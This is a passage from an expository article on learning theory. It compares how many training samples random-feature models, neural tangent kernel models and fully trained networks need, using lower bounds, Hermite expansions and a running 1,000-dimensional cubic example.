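# Random features and trained features: how many samples neural networks need

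## Fixed random weights and why theory studied them, 2007–2018

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image encoded as a list of numbers, into a prediction. Each of its layers computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights, usually by gradient descent (many small changes, each in the direction that most reduces the error), until the predictions match the labels in a set of examples. The quantities that the inner layers compute are called features. Training shapes these features to the task, and many researchers regard this as the main source of neural networks' power.

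Training all of a network's weights makes it hard to analyse, because the error is a complicated function of all the weights at once. Theorists have therefore often studied a simplified network, whose inner weights stay at random values while only the output weights learn. This network can be analysed exactly, but it doesn't learn features. For some tasks it needs far more training examples than the same network with all its weights trained. Since about 2019, many papers have studied how many more it needs, and under which assumptions. The models they compare date from the decade before.

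### The network and its frozen variants

Most of the theory concerns a network with a single hidden layer, which has two layers of weights:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to N.

The input x is a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. The network has N hidden units, or neurons, and N is its width. Each unit has its own weight vector wⱼ and offset bⱼ. The inner product ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ measures how far the input extends in the direction wⱼ, so each unit responds to one direction. The activation function σ is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z). The output weights aⱼ combine the units' outputs into a prediction.

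All weights start at random values. Three models share this starting point and differ in what training may change.

| Model | What stays frozen | What training changes | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature model | wⱼ and bⱼ | aⱼ | N hidden units with random weights |
| Neural tangent kernel (NTK) model | The gradient of the network at its initial weights | A displacement of every weight, which enters linearly | The entries of that gradient, about N(d + 1) of them |
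| Fully trained network | Nothing | aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ | Hidden units that come to depend on the data and labels |

The random feature model and the NTK model are both fixed-feature models, meaning they are linear predictors on features chosen before any training label is used. Both are linear in the trained weights but can be highly nonlinear in the input x.

The sample complexity of a learning method is the number n of training examples it needs to reach a given error on new inputs. Theorists usually state it as a rate of growth in the input dimension d, so a method with sample complexity of order d² needs four times as many examples when d doubles. The number of features N and the running time are separate quantities, although all three often grow together and papers often give them in similar notation.

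### Random features as a sampled kernel

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) traces networks with random, untrained connections to Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron machine of the 1950s. Their modern use came out of kernel methods. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity between two inputs as the inner product of two lists of features, φ(x) and φ(x′), which may be infinitely long. A kernel method fits a linear predictor in these features without writing them out, because the solution always has the form Σᵢ cᵢ K(xᵢ, x), with one coefficient for each training example. This is slow on large datasets because the table of similarities between all pairs of n examples has n² entries. In 2007 a nonlinear support vector machine, the leading kernel method for classification, could take days to train on half a million examples.

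In 2007, Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* proposed replacing a kernel's infinite list of features with a short random one. Their construction applies to kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). By Bochner's theorem, any such kernel, properly scaled, is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution over frequency vectors ω, so it equals the average of cos(⟨ω, x − x′⟩) over ω drawn from that distribution. The method draws D random frequencies and uses the cosine and sine of ⟨ω, x⟩ for each as features. The scaled inner product of the feature vectors of x and x′ is a sample average that estimates K(x, x′), and for a fixed pair of inputs the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2). To approximate the kernel for all pairs in a bounded region at once, D of order d/ε² suffices for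 d-dimensional inputs, up to logarithms. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, then fits a linear model to the features.

A hidden layer with random weights does the same job for a different kernel. If the wⱼ are independent draws from one distribution, then the scaled inner product of the hidden units at x and at x′ estimates

K(x, x′) = E_w[σ(⟨w, x⟩) σ(⟨w, x′⟩)],

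where E_w denotes the average over random w. For ReLU units and a weight distribution that favours no direction, the average has an explicit form, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, reproduce: up to a constant it is ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ ((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ), where φ is the angle between x and x′. Only lengths and the angle enter. If the labels depend on one particular direction of input space, nothing in this kernel singles that direction out.

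Rahimi and Recht's experiments show that random features can reduce running time without reducing the number of training examples. On the Forest Cover dataset, with 522,000 examples in 54 dimensions, an exact support vector machine took 44 hours and misclassified 2.2% of the test points. A second kind of random feature, which records which cell of a randomly shifted grid an input falls into, gave the same error in 25 minutes, about a hundredth of the time. The cosine features, with D = 5,000, misclassified 11.6%, so the choice of random feature matters as well as the number.

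Adding features does not substitute for adding samples. Celentano, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models*, cite a theorem that applies under certain concentration assumptions on the features. It shows that a random feature model with N features, trained on n samples, has nearly the same test error as its kernel method once N exceeds n^(1+ε) for some small ε > 0. Widening the hidden layer brings the model closer to the kernel method, whose test error still depends on n.

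### The neural tangent kernel and the lazy regime

In a random feature model the analyst freezes the hidden weights by decree. Work from 2018 arrived at fixed features by another route, through networks in which every weight is free to move and none moves far. Write θ for all the weights together and θ₀ for their initial values. To first order,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩,

where ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the displacement θ − θ₀, so the derivatives act as features. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write them out for the two-layer network without offsets. The derivative with respect to aⱼ is σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), which is the random feature from before. The derivative with respect to wⱼ is aⱼ σ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) x, which adds d further features for every hidden unit.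 The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two such gradients:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩.

For the two-layer network it is a sum of two random-feature kernels, one for each layer of weights.

The kernel earns its place through the equation of training. Suppose that gradient descent with very small steps reduces half the mean squared error on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Each weight then moves in proportion to the errors multiplied by the derivatives of the output, and the chain rule gives the change of the prediction at any input x:

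df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K_t(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Here K_t is the tangent kernel at the current weights. The equation holds for any differentiable network, but K_t normally changes with the weights, which makes the equation no easier to solve than the original problem. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that, in the limit of infinite width, it stays constant over any fixed training time. The initial kernel also no longer depends on the random draw of the weights in that limit. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with a smooth activation function and a factor of 1/√width in each layer, and it takes the layer widths to infinity one after another. For squared error, the training dynamics become linear in the limit, and the error along each kernel principal component of the data shrinks like exp(−λt), where λ is the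 component's eigenvalue. In their simulations with ReLU networks of depth four, the kernel grew visibly within 200 training steps at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000.

Width, however, is only part of the cause. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any differentiable model behaves like its first-order expansion if its output starts near zero and a large constant α multiplies that output. To change the prediction by a given amount, the weights then need to travel only a distance of order 1/α. Over so short a distance the gradient barely changes, and the expansion remains accurate until training ends. For a fixed training time they prove that the weights move by O(1/α) and that the outputs of the true and the linearized model differ by O(1/α). They call this lazy training. For squared error, a sufficient condition is that the quantity

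κ = ‖h(θ₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(θ₀)‖ / ‖Dh(θ₀)‖²

be much smaller than one, where h is the model, y* the target, and Dh and D²h the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Multiplying the model by α divides κ by α, provided that the initial output stays bounded.

The same reasoning explains why some wide networks are lazy and others are not. Suppose the sum over hidden units is multiplied by a factor s(N), and training moves each of the N weight vectors by a small amount δ in whichever direction reduces the loss. The contributions add up, so the output changes by about s(N)·N·δ. If s(N) = 1/√N, changing the output by an amount of order one requires δ of order only 1/√N, which vanishes as the network grows. If s(N) = 1/N, the weights must move by an amount of order one at any width. This is consistent with the bound of Chizat and colleagues, in which κ is at most of order 1/√N +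 1/(N·s(N)) for hidden units whose random contributions average to zero.

They also trained networks of both kinds on labels from a small "teacher" network with three ReLU units in 100 dimensions. Test error rose with width under the 1/√N scaling and stayed close to zero under the 1/N scaling. The task suits feature learning unusually well because its labels depend on only three directions. The experiment therefore shows that the two regimes can differ, but it doesn't measure how much they differ on ordinary data.

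### What freezing makes possible

With fixed features, squared error is a convex function of the trained weights, so every local minimum is global, and ridge regression has a closed-form solution. For a lazy network, this convexity carries over to the original training problem. Misiakiewicz and Montanari summarize theorems showing that when the linearization is accurate, the training error after time t is at most its initial value multiplied by exp(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is the square of the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists the features of all training examples. If λ₀ is positive, the training error falls to zero exponentially. These theorems proved that gradient descent can make a large nonlinear network fit its training data perfectly, which practitioners had long observed but nobody could explain in general.

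Yehudai and Shamir examined a series of such proofs and found that they relied on fixed random features, sometimes explicitly and sometimes not. In one family of proofs, the step size and number of steps are set so that the inner weights stay near their initial values, which leaves a linear predictor on random hidden units. Another family uses the fact that a ReLU outputs ⟨w, x⟩ when that number is positive and zero otherwise. If few units switch between the two cases during training, the network is close to a linear function of fixed features, even though the inner weights change. In both families, the guarantees cover only functions that random features can already capture.

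The early guarantees were also loose. In a positive result, Yehudai and Shamir show that, under conditions on the activation function, stochastic gradient descent with one example per step does nearly as well as the best polynomial of degree k with bounded coefficients. The number of steps in their theorem grows as (12d)^(4k²), where d is the input dimension. This is polynomial in d for a fixed degree, but for a cubic it grows as the 36th power of d. Such a theorem shows that learning is possible in principle but gives little information about how many examples a network needs.

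Exact error formulas came next, and they are probably the greatest benefit of freezing the weights. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) derived the limiting test error for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, as the number of features N, the number of samples n and the input dimension d grow in fixed proportion. The error is an explicit function of N/d, n/d, the noise in the labels, the ridge penalty, the strength of the linear and nonlinear parts of the target, and a few averages of the activation function. With a very small penalty, the error peaks where N equals n and then falls again as the network widens, a pattern known as double descent. The lowest error often occurs with many more features than samples. Because N, n and d can be varied separately in the formula, one can calculate the effect of each.

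A more general formula shows where the sample complexity of fixed-feature models comes from. Suppose that the features have covariance eigenvalues σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and that the target has coefficient βₖ along the k-th eigenvector. Misiakiewicz and Montanari define an effective penalty λ* as the solution of

n(1 − λ/λ*) = Σₖ σₖ/(σₖ + λ*),

where λ is the penalty that the user chose. Without label noise, the test error is then proportional to

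Σₖ σₖ βₖ² (λ*/(σₖ + λ*))².

A component whose eigenvalue lies far above λ* contributes almost nothing to the error, since the model has learned it. A component far below λ* contributes nearly its full strength. More samples lower λ*, so the model learns more components, but at most 2n can lie above λ*, because each of these adds at least one half to the sum in the equation for λ*, and that sum cannot exceed n. The order in which the model learns components depends on the kernel and the distribution of the inputs, not on the labels. A fixed-feature model therefore needs many samples to learn a target made of late components, however simple the target looks in other terms. The proof of the formula requires concentration assumptions that random feature and NTK models do not meet, but Misiakiewicz and Montanari report that it still predicts their behaviour correctly.

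### Wide limits in which the weights move

Features can change during training even at infinite width. Under the 1/N scaling, a two-layer network approaches the mean-field limit as its width grows, and a partial differential equation describes how training changes the distribution of the hidden units' weights. Several groups developed this limit in 2018, including Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen. For deeper networks, Greg Yang and Edward Hu compared ways of scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. In 2020 they identified one, the maximal update parametrization, under which training still changes every layer's features noticeably as the width grows. These limits allow feature learning but lack the constant kernel and the closed-form solution and exact error formulas that follow from it.

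### Targets that depend on a few directions

To compare frozen and trained networks, theorists need target functions for which the choice of features matters. The most common is the single-index model, y = g(⟨w*, x⟩), in which the label depends only on the input's projection onto one hidden direction w*. A multi-index model depends on a few directions, y = g(⟨u₁, x⟩, …, ⟨u_r, x⟩), with r much smaller than the input dimension d. Statisticians also call these ridge functions, a name unrelated to ridge regression.

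Celentano and colleagues explain why such targets strain a kernel method. The functions available to it are averages of a(w)σ(⟨w, x⟩) over random w, and it penalizes the average of a(w)². Suppose that the target is itself a single neuron, σ(⟨w*, x⟩), with a non-polynomial activation function. The coefficient a(w) would have to vanish everywhere except in an infinitely sharp spike at w*, and the penalty on such a spike is infinite. (From 2019 onwards, several papers turned this difficulty into lower bounds on the number of samples.)

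Celentano and colleagues kept the random weights and studied a penalty on the average of |a(w)|^p, which tolerates spikes better as p decreases toward 1. For p strictly between 1 and 2, a number of random features polynomial in n is enough to approximate the solution, but the exponent in their bound diverges as p approaches 1. At p = 1, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to solve every instance efficiently. This worst-case result does not settle whether the problem is hard for well-behaved inputs, such as the independent Gaussian inputs that much of the later theory assumes.

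With Gaussian inputs and a w* of length one, z = ⟨w*, x⟩ is a standard Gaussian variable whatever the direction. The natural way to take a function of z apart is the Hermite expansion, which writes it as a sum of the polynomials

He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, and so on.

These polynomials are orthogonal, so the average of Heⱼ(z)Heₖ(z) is zero when j and k differ. It is k! when they are equal. Any function g with finite variance can be written as Σₖ cₖ Heₖ(z), with coefficients cₖ = E[g(z)Heₖ(z)]/k!. For the ReLU, the first three coefficients are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.20, and the coefficient of He₃ is exactly zero. That coefficient becomes nonzero once the unit has an offset, which is one reason to keep bⱼ in the network. The formula of Mei and Montanari depends on the activation function through averages that include E[σ(G)] and E[Gσ(G)] for a Gaussian G, which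 are the coefficients c₀ and c₁ of σ.

The expansion is useful above all because of what it implies for two different directions. If w and w* both have length one, then

E[Heₖ(⟨w, x⟩) Heₖ(⟨w*, x⟩)] = k! ⟨w, w*⟩ᵏ,

and terms of different degree do not interact. The degree of a component thus determines how quickly its signal fades when a hidden unit points the wrong way.

### A running example in 1,000 dimensions

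A single target makes the sample counts of different methods comparable. Let the input x consist of d = 1,000 independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let the label be

y = He₃(⟨w*, x⟩) = ⟨w*, x⟩³ − 3⟨w*, x⟩,

without noise. The learner may know the form of the function but does not know w*, a list of 1,000 numbers. The average of y² is 3! = 6, so a predictor that always answers zero has a mean squared error of 6. To learn the target means to bring the error down to a small fraction of that.

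Subtracting 3⟨w*, x⟩ removes a simple way to find w*. If the label were the plain cube ⟨w*, x⟩³, the average of y·x over many examples would be 3w*, which reveals the direction. With He₃ that average is zero, and so is the average of y times any product of two input coordinates. Only averages of y times a product of three or more coordinates carry information about w*.

A random direction in 1,000 dimensions typically has an inner product of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, with w*. The correlation of its cubic component with the target is the cube of that number, about 0.00003, by the formula for two directions. A hidden unit in a random feature model keeps this low correlation, and the model has to combine a great many such units to make its prediction. Gradient descent can turn a trained hidden unit towards w*, where the correlation is one, if the data provide a strong enough signal.

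Theorems give the sample counts for this target as powers of d, with constants and logarithmic factors that vary from paper to paper. Without those factors, at d = 1,000, order d means 1,000 examples, order d^(3/2) about 32,000, order d² one million and order d³ one billion. These figures are for comparing growth rates, and the count in a real experiment could differ from any of them by a large constant factor.

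## Proofs that fixed features need more samples, 2019–2021

A proof that a fixed-feature model needs more samples than a trained network must rule out every way of combining the model's features. Between 2019 and 2021, theorists found two arguments that do this. The first, dimension counting, applies to any fixed features and shows that the model must fail on some target. The second uses rotational symmetry and applies to a narrower class of kernels, but it gives the exact power of d in the number of samples needed for each target.

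### Counting dimensions

The idea is easiest to see with linear functions. Yehudai and Shamir consider Gaussian inputs x in d dimensions, a target ⟨w*, x⟩ with w* of length one, and r features ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ with random directions wᵢ. Every combination of these features is a linear function whose weight vector lies in the span of the wᵢ, a random r-dimensional subspace. On average, this subspace captures a fraction r/d of the squared length of w*, and the rest is error. Yehudai and Shamir prove that if r is at most d/2, the mean squared error is at least 1/4, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in d.

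The price is modest here because a d-dimensional space has only d independent linear functions. It has far more nonlinear ones. Suppose that the target could be any of t functions h₁, …, h_t, each with an average square of one, and that the average product of any two is zero. Fix N features. Their combinations form a space of dimension at most N, with an orthonormal basis g₁, …, g_N. The best approximation to hⱼ in this space has an average square of

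pⱼ = Σᵢ E[gᵢ(x) hⱼ(x)]²,

and leaves an error of 1 − pⱼ. For a single gᵢ, the squares E[gᵢhⱼ]² add up to at most one over all the targets, because gᵢ itself has an average square of one (Bessel's inequality). The sum of all the pⱼ is therefore at most N, and the average error over the t targets is at least 1 − N/t. Drawing the features at random doesn't help, since the bound holds for every draw.

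Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, prove a version for targets that are only nearly uncorrelated. The bound becomes λ(1 − N/t), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the t × t table of average products E[hᵢhⱼ]. If no two targets have a correlation above 1/(2t) in size, λ is at least one half. (They phrase the result as a lower bound on an approximate form of dimension complexity, the number of fixed features that a linear predictor needs for a whole class.)

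The bound on the number of features N also gives a bound on the number of samples n for kernel methods, even when the kernel has infinitely many features. A kernel method's prediction combines only n functions K(xᵢ, x), one for each training example, and these do not depend on the labels, so the same count applies with n in place of N. Kamath and colleagues prove this sample bound for every learning rule that trades training error against the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The bound need not hold for other penalties. With one feature for each candidate target and a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, a linear method can learn any finite class about as well as a direct search through the candidates, but it must compute with all those features explicitly, which kernels were meant to avoid.

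Parities show how large t can be. The inputs are strings of m bits, each +1 or −1, and a parity is the product of the bits in some subset. There are 2^m parities, all uncorrelated when the inputs are uniformly random. With 30 bits there are about 1.07 billion, so halving the error on a typical parity takes more than 500 million fixed features, or as many training examples for a kernel method. This alone doesn't favour trained networks, because gradient descent also has difficulty learning parities of many uniformly random bits. Proving that trained networks have an advantage requires a large set of uncorrelated targets that gradient descent can learn easily.

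### A single neuron

Yehudai and Shamir found such targets in the smallest possible network, a single ReLU neuron max(0, ⟨w*, x⟩ + b*) with Gaussian inputs. Earlier work had shown that gradient-based methods learn such a neuron, at least without the offset b*. The lower bound takes a weight vector of length d³ and an offset of size at most 6d⁴ + 1. If a combination Σᵢ uᵢfᵢ(x) of r random features approximates this neuron with a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then with high probability

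r · maxᵢ |uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the weights must be exponential in d. The features can be almost anything chosen without knowledge of the target, such as the outputs of a deep network with random weights or the functions K(xᵢ, x) of a kernel method. When the features begin with a random linear map that favours no direction, the bound holds for every direction of w*. For general features it holds for at least one.

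The proof adds about 6d² ReLU units, with suitable signs, to form a zigzag function ψ that rises and falls at regular intervals. It then applies ψ to ⟨w, x⟩, where w has length d and a random direction. Because ⟨w, x⟩ varies over a range of order d, ψ(⟨w, x⟩) oscillates many times across typical inputs. When multiplied by any fixed function f and averaged over x, these oscillations almost cancel. The average of E[f(x)ψ(⟨w, x⟩)]² over the directions w is at most 20 exp(−cd) times the average square of f, while the average square of ψ(⟨w, x⟩) is at least 1/6. A sum of features can therefore correlate noticeably with ψ(⟨w, x⟩) only if exponentially many features contribute or some weights are exponentially large. If the features could fit every ReLU unit in ψ accurately without meeting either condition, the sum of those fits would also fit ψ, so they must fail to fit at least one of these units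 accurately.

The proof needs the condition on the weights because it adds up the correlations one feature at a time. This leaves open whether a moderate number of features with enormous, nearly cancelling weights could approximate the neuron. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that they could not, and Kamath and colleagues proved it by counting dimensions. They choose exponentially many directions w for which the waves are so nearly uncorrelated that the bound with λ = 1/2 applies, and that bound does not depend on the size of the features' weights. A fixed set of features must therefore be exponentially large to bring the mean squared error below a constant for every neuron with weights of order at most d³ and an offset of order at most d⁴, and a kernel method needs exponentially many samples to do the same.

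These neurons, however, have unusually large weights. In 1,000 dimensions, the weight vector has length one billion. With a moderate offset, the neuron's outputs are of order d³, so an error of 1/50 is a relative error of about 1/d⁶. The exponential bound therefore applies to extreme accuracy or, equivalently, to very sharp kinks. For a neuron with a weight vector of length one and a fixed relative accuracy, a polynomial number of features is enough, and the question becomes which power of d is needed.

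### Rotational symmetry and the degree of the target

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, answer this question for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d, which in high dimensions behave much like Gaussian inputs. They study kernels that depend only on the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩, so rotating all the inputs together leaves the kernel unchanged. The random-feature kernel of the previous section has this property, and so does the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth with independent Gaussian initial weights.

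The argument begins by writing any function on the sphere as a sum of a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. Parts of different degree are uncorrelated. There are about dᵏ/k! independent functions of degree k, so for d = 1,000 there are 1,000 linear functions, about 500,000 quadratic ones and about 167 million cubic ones.

By symmetry, all functions of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. For example, a rotation can turn a cubic function of one direction into the same cubic function of any other without changing the kernel, so both must have the same eigenvalue. The kernel's total weight on degree k is bounded and spread evenly over about dᵏ/k! functions, so each has an eigenvalue of order 1/dᵏ at most. As the previous section described, a fixed-feature method learns components in the order of their eigenvalues and can have learned at most about 2n of them. It therefore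 has to learn the one cubic function that matters together with the other 167 million, which takes on the order of d³ samples.

The theorem makes this exact in the limit of large d. If n ≤ d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the test error of any kernel method with a rotationally invariant kernel is at least the average square of f_{>ℓ}, up to a vanishing term, where f_{>ℓ} is the part of the target f of degree above ℓ. If n is also well above d^ℓ log d, kernel ridge regression with a small enough penalty reaches this error, provided the kernel puts enough weight on every degree up to ℓ. It then learns all of the part of f of degree at most ℓ and none of the rest.

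Plotted against log n/log d, the error is a staircase that drops near whole numbers and is flat in between. In 1,000 dimensions, d^2.1 is about 2 million samples and d^2.9 is about 500 million, but in the theorem's limit the error is the same for both. Most earlier bounds concerned the hardest function in some large class, whereas this theorem gives the error for each particular target function.

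In the running example, the target He₃(⟨w*, x⟩) is purely of degree three, apart from a correction on the sphere that vanishes for large d. Ghorbani and colleagues use the same function, written x₁³ − 3x₁, and conclude that no network in the lazy regime can beat the constant predictor on it unless n is at least d^(3−δ). Kernel methods therefore need on the order of d³ samples, or 10⁹ at d = 1,000.

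Dimension counting gives a check at finite d, here d = 1,000. If w* is equally likely to point in any direction, the normalized cubic targets are spread evenly over the space of cubic functions on the sphere, which has 167,166,000 dimensions. A kernel method with n samples can only produce functions in an n-dimensional space, so on average it captures at most a fraction n/167,166,000 of the target. With d², or one million, samples, that is 0.6%. This version doesn't require the kernel to be rotationally invariant, because averaging over w* supplies the symmetry. The method has to estimate 167 million coefficients, although the only unknowns are the 1,000 entries of w*.

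### What gradient descent needs for one neuron

To compare fixed features with a trained model, Ghorbani and colleagues return to the single neuron σ(⟨w*, x⟩), now with w* of length one. Mei, Bai and Montanari had shown that, under technical conditions on σ, gradient descent on one neuron with the same activation function learns this target from about d log d samples (about 7,000 at d = 1,000), with test error of order (d log d)/n. A rotationally invariant kernel cannot learn the part of σ above degree ℓ as long as n stays below d^(ℓ+1). If σ is not a polynomial, the kernel therefore keeps some error however large a fixed power of d we choose for n.

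How much error remains depends on σ. In the Hermite expansion of a plain ReLU without offset, the linear part accounts for about 73% of the variance and the quadratic part for another 23%. With somewhat more than d² samples, a suitable kernel method therefore leaves only about 3.3% of the variance unexplained. The next improvement comes at d⁴ samples, because the cubic coefficient is zero. The gap is between d and d² samples if the goal is to explain 95% of the variance, and far larger if the goal is 99%. The running example is much harder for a kernel than an ordinary ReLU neuron because it has no linear or quadratic part.

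This problem is also harder for gradient descent, and the d log d theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem compares a kernel with a one-neuron model that already has the right activation function, so it doesn't establish how many samples a general network would need to find w*.

The same stepwise pattern appears when samples are unlimited and the width N is the constraint. A random feature model with N between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) hidden units fits the part of the target of degree at most ℓ. The NTK model with the same number of units reaches degree ℓ + 1 because each unit contributes d features, and the two models perform equally well when they have the same number of trained parameters. In simulations with 20 to 100 dimensions, random features did no better than a constant on a simple quadratic target. The NTK model learned the quadratic but failed on a sum of cubics in 30 and 50 dimensions. This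 cubic target is structured along the coordinate axes, and a network with hidden weights along those axes fitted it much better when only the output weights were trained. Choosing those hidden weights required knowing the target, so the simulation shows that good features exist but not that gradient descent finds them.

### Samples in proportion to the dimension

Many exact formulas, including Mei and Montanari's, assume that n grows in proportion to d. In that regime a kernel method is nearly a linear model. The reason lies in the table of similarities between the training inputs. Write the kernel as h(⟨x, x′⟩/d). For an input and itself the argument is one. For two different random inputs it is about 1/√d, or 0.03 at d = 1,000, and the Taylor expansion

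h(s) = h(0) + h′(0)s + h″(0)s²/2 + …

converges quickly there. The quadratic term is of order 0.001 and the cubic term of order 0.00003. Up to a constant shift, Noureddine El Karoui's theorem gives the whole table as

H ≈ h′(0)G + (h(1) − h′(0))I,

where G holds the inner products ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/d and I is the identity matrix.

Ordinary linear regression uses the matrix G, and the multiple of the identity acts like an additional ridge penalty. The kernel's nonlinearity contributes only that penalty, since with n of order d there are too few pairs of inputs for the small quadratic terms to improve predictions. A random feature model with many hidden units behaves the same way. It can fit the training labels perfectly and still predict new labels only through the linear part of the target. It learns nothing on the running example, which has no linear part. A proportional analysis of frozen weights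 can therefore describe the effects of noise, width and penalty accurately while leaving out almost everything nonlinear that a network could learn.

### Residual networks and parities

Two other papers study separations on targets richer than a single neuron. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, consider residual networks, in which a layer adds its output to its input. They prove that, for any input distribution, trained networks efficiently learn a class of functions that includes three-layer residual networks with smooth activations. For some simple functions in the class, the trained network reaches a much smaller test error than any kernel method with the same number of examples. The gap is polynomial, so a kernel method could still learn these functions in polynomial time with more data. Later work on hierarchical targets produced larger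 gaps.

In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) obtained an exponential gap by choosing a Specific input distribution. The label is the product of k of the m input bits, with k odd and at least three. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1 with equal probability, and the remaining bits are random. Because k is odd, the label there equals each relevant bit. Over the whole distribution, each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, and the irrelevant bits have none.

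A single large gradient step gives the relevant bits a large weight in many hidden units and leaves the irrelevant bits with almost none. These units then compute functions of the sum of the relevant bits, and a linear output layer can combine those functions into the parity. Further gradient descent on both layers finds the output weights and barely changes the hidden weights.

A fixed-feature model can use the correlation too, but only up to a point. Daniely and Malach measure error by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which equals one for a predictor that always outputs zero. For N features with values between −1 and 1, weights of total length at most B, and k ≤ m/16, they prove that the loss for at least one choice of relevant bits is at least

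1/2 − B√N/(2ᵏ√2).

A predictor that copies one relevant bit has a hinge loss of exactly 1/2 and classifies 75% of the inputs correctly. A linear method can achieve a substantially lower hinge loss for every choice of bits only if B√N is exponential in k.

The positive half of the result holds only under narrow conditions. The theorem allows k up to about the tenth root of m, but its error bound contains the terms k⁸/√q and qk/√m, where the network has 2q hidden units. Both are small only if m is well above the 34th power of k, which is already about 10¹⁶ for k = 3. The theorem also assumes that gradient descent uses the exact average gradient over the distribution, as if data were unlimited, so it gives no sample count. An experiment on whether the sum of three handwritten MNIST digits is even or odd suggests that the effect doesn't depend on such extreme values. A trained ReLU network with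 512 hidden units reached almost 80% accuracy, while random features and a network held in the NTK regime barely beat chance. With a single digit, all the models did about equally well.

Nearly all these lower bounds are for squared error or hinge loss, and much less is known about the fraction of misclassified inputs. Kamath and colleagues prove a bound on misclassification when the label equals one of m input bits. Fixed features then need on the order of m samples, while a direct search for the right bit needs on the order of log m. They also explain why stronger bounds are hard to prove. A proof that the number of features needed for an explicit class grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits describing an input and a target would also settle a long-standing problem about the size of two-layer threshold circuits.

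### Does the tangent kernel always get a start?

In the parity example a linear method already has a clear advantage over guessing, and gradient descent builds on the same correlations. Eran Malach, Pritish Kamath, Emmanuel Abbe and Nathan Srebro asked in 2021 whether this must be so, in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*. Suppose that a network outputs zero for every input at initialization and trains on squared error. The first gradient is then, up to a constant factor,

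−E[y ∇f(x; θ₀)],

which is a list of correlations between the label y and the features of the NTK. If all of them are zero, gradient descent never moves. If they are smaller than the precision of the gradient estimates, it moves only at random. When gradient descent does succeed, at least one tangent feature must correlate with the label, and a linear predictor on that feature beats guessing.

Under conditions of this kind, they prove that gradient descent can reach a small error only if a related tangent kernel has some advantage over guessing. That advantage can be tiny even when gradient descent becomes arbitrarily accurate. Without these conditions the advantage can vanish, and gradient descent can learn some problems on which no kernel method does noticeably better than chance. The initialization matters because a network that starts from a nonzero function can receive a gradient that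 carries information about the inputs even when the label correlates with none of its initial features. In practice the difference between a tiny advantage and none may not matter much, since a kernel that explains a millionth of the variance is of little use.

### Inputs that vary mostly in the relevant directions

The symmetry argument assumes that the inputs are distributed the same way in every direction. Real data rarely are, and by 2020 kernel methods had come close to the accuracy of trained networks on several image datasets. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) reconciles these results with the lower bounds by dropping the assumption. In its spiked covariates model, the target depends on only d₀ of the d input directions, with d₀ much smaller than d. The inputs have variance r² in each of these signal directions and variance one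 in each of the others. The kernel is still rotationally invariant and contains no information about which directions matter.

Kernel ridge regression then follows the same staircase, but with the effective dimension

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

in place of d. Learning the part of the target of degree ℓ takes slightly more than d_eff^ℓ samples. One way to understand the formula is to divide the total variance of the inputs, about d₀r² + d, by the variance in one signal direction. The result, d₀ + d/r², is within a factor of two of d_eff. When r is large, the signal directions dominate the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩, so two inputs count as similar mainly when they agree in the directions that determine the label. The inputs do for the kernel what training would otherwise have to do for the features.

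The effect on the running example can be large. Suppose w* lies in a subspace of d₀ = 10 signal directions, and we rescale the target so that it remains He₃ of a variable with variance one.

| Variance r² in the signal directions | Effective dimension | Order of the kernel's sample count, d_eff³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all directions alike) | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

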